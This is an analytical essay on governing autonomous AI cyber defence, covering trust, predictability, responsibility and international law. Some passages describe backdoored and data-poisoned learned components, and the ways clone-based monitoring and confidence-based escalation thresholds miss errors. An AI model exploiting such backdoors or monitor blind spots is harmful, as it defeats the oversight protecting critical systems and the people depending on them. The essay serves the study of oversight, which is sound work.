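A government that fears faster attacks must still decide whether it may let software cut people off when nobody can predict which people the software will select. Philosophers have mostly treated this as a question of trust and blame. Lawyers have asked what a state owes other states when its software acts.

### Trust and reliance

In *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* (2019), Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi reject trust in AI for cybersecurity but accept reliance on it. They define trust as handing over a task with little or no control over how it is done. Under reliance, whoever delegates the task keeps some control, including the power to stop it.

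Taddeo and colleagues argue that trust requires past behaviour that supports a prediction of future behaviour, and that whoever delegates must also weigh the risk that the prediction is wrong. On their account, trust is unjustified when the expected behaviour is too unlikely or when nobody can assess how likely it is. They think learned components don't meet this standard because an attacker may have planted a backdoor, a hidden association that changes the output only when a certain trigger appears. Until then the component passes every test, so a clean record doesn't show that it is sound. They cite a study of a system that set drug doses, in which adding 8 per cent false data to the training set changed the doses of half the patients by about 75 per cent.

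The same reasoning seems to apply to people. An administrator with a spotless ten-year record may be working for a rival, yet organisations still give administrators wide powers. But they also vet administrators, log what they do and can prosecute them, so the relationship is closer to reliance than to trust. A detector with a backdoor could also act on every machine in a country at once, which no single employee can do.

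Taddeo and colleagues want delegation to continue under control, which is a milder conclusion than their title suggests. Software that isolates laptops without approval would count as reliance if it operated under a cap and staff could reverse each isolation. Their argument therefore rules out only unlimited and unwatched enforcement. The three conditions they set for systems that protect critical national infrastructure matter much more.

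The first proposal is that suppliers should develop their models in house and collect and check their own data. This would prevent many attacks through rented cloud services, but it would also exclude most language-model agents, since few suppliers can train a large model themselves.

The second is adversarial training, in which the component learns from inputs designed to fool it. In the *REPLICANT* tests, this almost ended evasion but did little to help detectors recognise new malware.

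The third condition is constant monitoring against a clone, a copy of the system that runs in a controlled environment. Staff regularly attack the clone to establish how the system should behave, and they are alerted if the deployed copy departs from this baseline by more than a set threshold. This can reveal that someone has tampered with the deployed copy or that it has learned something odd from live traffic, but not that both copies make the same mistake. When Microsoft's model marked Adobe messages as spam, an identical model given the same messages would presumably have done so too. Taddeo and colleagues suggest that a threshold of zero may suit systems that meet their other two conditions. That would be unworkable for most language models, because two healthy copies would often behave differently.

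They accept that these measures may cost too much for an average business, and insist on all three only for national security and defence.

### How much unpredictability is acceptable

Taddeo also led the team that wrote the 2022 report *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, which argues that no amount of care removes the problem. Design, development and deployment each introduce errors that nobody can fully list, and even a system without errors may produce results that are formally correct but unwanted. For example, a responder might isolate an infected hospital server during surgery, exactly as its policy requires.

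The central recommendation of the report's eight is to regulate teams of people and machines instead of the AI system alone, with shared standards for how to compose them, certificates of predictability and regular audits. Officials who weigh the benefits and drawbacks of using a system should count its unpredictability as a drawback, including possible effects on human rights and democratic values. Decisions with greater impact carry a higher duty of care and a lower acceptable risk.

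Taddeo and colleagues suggest deciding how low the risk should be by adapting ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a principle from British safety law. Under ALARP, an owner must keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a hospital could hire a night analyst for £60,000 a year to prevent mistaken disconnections of a server, each of which does £5,000 of harm. The hospital should hire the analyst if that would prevent 20 mistakes a year, a benefit of £100,000, but could reasonably refuse if it would prevent only two, a benefit of £10,000. When the component is unpredictable, its owner doesn't know how many mistakes the analyst would prevent, and so can't make this comparison.

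A cap lets the assessor put a limit on harm without relying on prediction. If a separate program allows at most one automatic disconnection a month, mistaken disconnections can do at most £60,000 of harm a year, provided the estimate of £5,000 each is right. Taddeo and colleagues add that an ALARP-based framework would not be enough by itself, and that the people involved also need further policy and training.

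*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* goes further and argues for putting predictability ahead of performance. The CAGE 2 results give reason to doubt such a strict ranking, because an owner who always preferred the predictable option would have chosen the simple written rule over trained responders that performed much better.

### The argument from speed

A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a US national-security publication, argues that some cyber defence should not require human approval. According to the essay, AI can cut the time needed for observation and analysis almost to nothing, but the whole process still runs at human speed if a person makes the decision. It predicts that an adversary that doesn't require human approval will be orders of magnitude faster.

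The essay's main evidence is the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between a flaw's disclosure and the first observed attack using it. Its average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker's makers project that it will fall below a minute by 2028. Mandiant had already put its own average at five days in 2023, so the two evidently count differently, and the tracker's dates should be read with caution.

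The tracker also covers only the time available to repair a flaw. A person who takes an hour to approve a patch may be too slow if attacks start within a minute, but that doesn't show that the same person would be too slow to approve isolating a laptop.

The essay also argues that approval is sometimes a formality, because a review adds little unless the reviewer repeats the software's work, in which case the software saves little time. At the company with 10,000 alarms a day, spending one minute on each would take 167 hours, or the full shifts of about 21 analysts. With three analysts, it would have to approve most actions almost unread.

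Wilson and Donnelly write in *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare* that the reviewer may end up exercising no judgement and serving as a "liability shield" who takes the blame for the system's decisions. They cite reports that Israeli operators sometimes spent as little as 20 seconds on each target that the Lavender system proposed in Gaza. That evidence is second-hand and concerns lethal force, but an analyst with a long queue of alarms and a habit of deferring to the machine (automation bias) could give each alarm similarly little scrutiny.

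Checking an answer can take much less work than producing it, which makes the dilemma less sharp. A reviewer who knows that a planned software update caused the alarm can reject an isolation in seconds without repeating the analysis. The essay accepts that reviewers in some workflows catch errors the AI missed, and that people should make most defence decisions. Its case for delegation therefore covers the actions where approval is both too slow and too shallow to help. For those actions, removing an empty approval at least makes clear that the organisation has delegated the decision.

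### Putting control into the design

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) proposes how to control such actions. It describes a "governance latency gap", which occurs when a system must act faster than human judgement, authorisation or accountability procedures allow in order to operate safely. Their example is an electricity grid that must isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading. In such cases, people have to decide in advance what the system may do.

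They set out four principles:

- Bounded autonomy: the operator documents an "autonomy envelope" of permitted actions, forbidden targets, time limits and fallbacks. A grid's software might filter traffic but never change the settings of the relays that protect equipment.
- Escalation thresholds: the system calls a person, or restricts itself to milder actions, when a stated limit is passed.
- Auditability: protected logs let outsiders reconstruct how an event led to an action, and which version of the model and policy was in use.
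- Cross-border assurance: operators notify neighbours of possible effects and agree in advance on channels and terms.

The first principle amounts to the permissions and expiry times that engineers already place around a responder. The second comes with a formula. The system must escalate if

t > T or c < τ_C or r > τ_R or x > τ_X,

where t is presumably the time an action has lasted, c is the system's confidence, r is the estimated risk and x is the estimated effect on outsiders. T and the three values of τ are limits that people choose.

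This rule depends on accurate estimates. A detector can be confident and wrong, as the experiments on malware showed, and x will be zero if nobody recorded that a neighbour depends on the blocked address. The rule therefore escalates the cases that the system recognises as doubtful, but not those it misjudges. The fixed limits in the envelope apply to both, so they deserve more weight than the thresholds.

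It is also unclear how many actions fall into the gap. Yazdinejad and colleagues say that fully agentic defence remains largely conceptual, and that grids keep automatic systems under tight constraints. At QNET the whole response took 128 seconds. An analyst could have approved that isolation without slowing it much, but only if they were awake and alert at the time.

### Who answers for an unforeseen failure

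Setting limits in advance moves the decision to the designers and owners, who may not have foreseen the case in which the system fails. Philosophers call the resulting problem a responsibility gap. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* traces the idea to Andreas Matthias, who argued that we can fairly blame people only for what they could to some degree predict and control, both of which machine learning makes harder.

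According to *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, when a conventional weapon fails, investigators can look for a mistake by its user, an earlier mistake by its developer or buyer, or physical damage. With a learned system, they may find none of these. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes a hypothetical case in which everyone takes reasonable care, but the weapon still makes an unlawful attack because of how it interacted with its surroundings. A cyber equivalent would be a well-tested national filter that cuts off an ambulance service because of a dependency nobody had recorded.

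One reply is that someone can be liable for harm without being to blame for it. Under strict liability in some legal systems, the keeper of a dangerous animal must pay for the harm it does even if the keeper was not at fault. A state could similarly promise to compensate anyone its filter wrongly blocks. Nobody might deserve blame for the ambulance failure, but the service would know whom to ask for repair, payment and an explanation. Compensation cannot undo a death, though, so an owner's ability to pay for the harm an action causes isn't always enough to justify delegating it.

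The gap in blame is also narrower than the example suggests. An owner who can't foresee a particular mistake can often foresee that mistakes of that kind will happen. An official might switch on a detector knowing that it will wrongly block about 100 domains a day, but not knowing which ones. We can fairly blame that official for failing to set a cap, provide a fast appeal or test the block on a small area first. Matthias's argument applies fully only to kinds of failure that careful people would not have considered.

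A more ordinary difficulty is that too many people are involved. *Find the Gap* calls this the problem of "many hands", in which organisations spread agency so widely that hardly anyone can answer to those harmed. A vendor trains the detector, a contractor sets the threshold, a manager accepts the default and a regulator approves the plan. The logs that Yazdinejad and colleagues require would show which component acted and under which version of the policy, but they would show who must answer for the harm only if somebody had accepted that duty beforehand, for example by signing the autonomy envelope.

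### A block at home that causes harm abroad

Responsibility is simpler to assign between states. Schmitt (2020) explains in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* that an act is internationally wrongful if it is attributable to a state and breaches one of that state's obligations.

Suppose country A's cyber agency runs a learned detector on the nation's internet traffic. The detector mistakes a burst of encrypted traffic for an attack and blocks a range of addresses for 40 minutes. Country B's tax office keeps its records in a data centre in A, and taxpayers in B cannot file their returns until the block ends.

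The block is attributable to A because the agency is an organ of the state. Schmitt writes that this holds whether or not the agency anticipated the consequences, or could have. Yazdinejad and colleagues claim instead that autonomous defence undermines attribution, because attribution depends on identifiable human intent. Schmitt's account is more convincing because it follows the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which lawyers widely treat as a statement of customary law. A therefore cannot avoid attribution by arguing that the system was unpredictable. But if a private internet provider had made the same block on its own initiative, the block would generally not be A's act, and Yazdinejad and colleagues are right that private companies will run most such systems.

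Whether A breached an obligation is harder to say. On the prevailing view, an operation violates another state's sovereignty if it causes physical damage there or permanently disables equipment, and a 40-minute outage does neither. France takes a much broader view, under which any effect that a foreign state produces on French territory by digital means may be a violation. The UK said in 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty applies to cyber operations at all. Schmitt rejects the British position but holds that passive defence, which operates within the defended system, will not violate sovereignty because it takes place inside the defending state. This reasoning is easy to accept for an ordinary firewall, but harder to accept for a defence whose main effects are in another country.

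B has a better argument, because interfering with an inherently governmental function, such as collecting taxes, can violate sovereignty without causing damage. But Schmitt considers it unsettled whether this applies to interference outside the victim's territory, as with the records stored in A. The separate ban on intervention covers only coercion, and A was not trying to force B to do anything.

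The law would hold A responsible for any breach despite the software's autonomy, but A may have stopped its neighbour B from collecting taxes without breaking any clear rule. B's taxpayers would then have to depend on diplomacy or on the tax office's contract with the data centre.

### Acting on a foreign server

Suppose A's system instead breaks into a server in B that appears to be directing an attack, and disables it. This is active defence, and it may well violate B's sovereignty. A could try to justify it as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make another state stop or repair an earlier wrong.

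In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, a study for NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia (CCDCOE), Stroppa examines whether software could meet the conditions. The table adds the notice requirement from the International Law Commission's articles.

| Condition | What the law requires | Could a learned system meet it? |
|---|---|---|
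| Earlier wrong | The other state must have committed an unlawful act against this one | Doubtful: software can detect an attack, but must also judge its legality and who is responsible |
| Notice | The injured state calls on the other to comply, announces its decision and offers to negotiate, unless urgent measures are needed to preserve its rights | Software can send a message instantly, but nobody could answer before it acts |
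| Purpose | The measure aims to end the wrong or obtain reparation, and stops when it succeeds | Partly: people can set the aim, but the system must recognise compliance |
| Proportionality | The measure fits the injury, the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake | Partly: a cap limits the scale, but the system may not know what depends on the server |
| Reversibility | The measure is reversible as far as possible | Yes, if designers permit only actions such as a temporary block |

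Attribution is the hardest condition to meet. Stroppa accepts that software can help identify the computer an attack came from. But linking that computer to a government requires other evidence, such as intelligence from human sources, and she thinks nobody can write a program to judge how reliable that evidence is. Language models can now read intelligence reports and draft an assessment, so her claim may be dated. However, a model can only assess the evidence it receives, and some of the evidence it needs may not exist when the attack begins.

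In CCDCOE's legal exercise *Scenario 05*, a victim state enters a suspect's networks without consent and only afterwards discovers that the suspect's military took part in the attacks. An automatic system would likewise often have to act before it had the evidence that might justify the action.

The International Law Commission's commentary warns that a state which takes countermeasures on its own assessment does so at its own risk, so a mistake would have legal consequences. If a system attributed 95 per cent of attacks correctly and struck back 200 times a year, it would hit the wrong state about ten times a year, and each of those strikes could be a wrongful act. A low average error rate is therefore little reassurance, especially if an attacker can choose whom the system blames. In its national position, which CCDCOE has collected, Brazil warns that attackers can disguise an operation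 so that the response falls on somebody innocent.

Self-defence wouldn't allow automatic systems to do more, because it requires an armed attack, and Stroppa notes that no state has publicly said a cyber operation reached that level. She concludes that automatic countermeasures are highly problematic, but that states may cautiously automate retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts). Refusing traffic at a state's own border could be such an act. The legal advice therefore fits the engineering advice reasonably well, since blocking traffic at home is also easier to limit, observe and reverse than an intrusion abroad.

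### Japan's procedure and Snowden's claim

Japan assigns people to the decisions that Stroppa finds software handles worst. Under its active cyber defence legislation, which parliament passed in May 2025, the police and the armed forces may enter and disable servers used in serious attacks, including servers abroad. They normally need prior approval from an independent oversight commission, and for a foreign server they must also consult the foreign minister. If there is no time for approval, they may act first and notify the commission afterwards.

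Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), told *Wired* magazine in 2014 about nearly the opposite arrangement. He said the agency was developing a program called MonsterMind that would detect and block foreign attacks as they began, and could also strike back with no person involved. He feared it would hit innocent third countries, because attackers often route their traffic through them. The NSA declined to comment and the claim remains unconfirmed, so it isn't evidence that any state has delegated retaliation.

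Breaking into foreign servers is presumably rare, so Japan's commission should be able to examine each case more carefully than an analyst with thousands of alarms can. The commission will offer less protection if officials come to use the emergency exception for most attacks, because it will then mainly review actions that have already happened. Even then, a person would have chosen the target, whereas MonsterMind, as Snowden described it, could have selected one without a person deciding.

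### Escalation between automated systems

Two automatic defences could also escalate against each other. Suppose each treats a foreign block as hostile and responds by blocking k times as many addresses, starting with 256. If k is 2 and each response takes a second, the blocking will cover all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses after 24 seconds. If k is one half, the blocks will total fewer than 512 addresses. Engineers can read k from a written rule, but a learned policy has no fixed k, and its operators cannot have tested it against a foreign system they have never seen.

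Wilson and Donnelly warn of "flash wars" that move too fast for humans to oversee, and recommend automatic circuit breakers. They also say that fully autonomous cyber war between AI systems is not currently possible. Much of their evidence comes from security vendors. Brazil says that fast cyber operations could lead to escalation with physical effects.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines 48 propositions about cyber conflict from earlier work, one of which is that it escalates within cyberspace but has not yet spread beyond it. Lohn also cites the idea that cyber operations can act as a "pressure release valve" between rivals. This history gives some reason for calm, but it comes from a period when people made most of the decisions and had time to stop. Lohn finds no single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders.

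A fixed limit on how far either system may go without a person would stop the exchange in the example, whatever the value of k. The notices to neighbours that Yazdinejad and colleagues propose could also help, but they would have to be automatic, because a telephone call between two governments would take longer than 24 seconds. The software on the other side would also have to treat a notice as a reason to wait. An attacker who could forge a notice could then hold the defence back.
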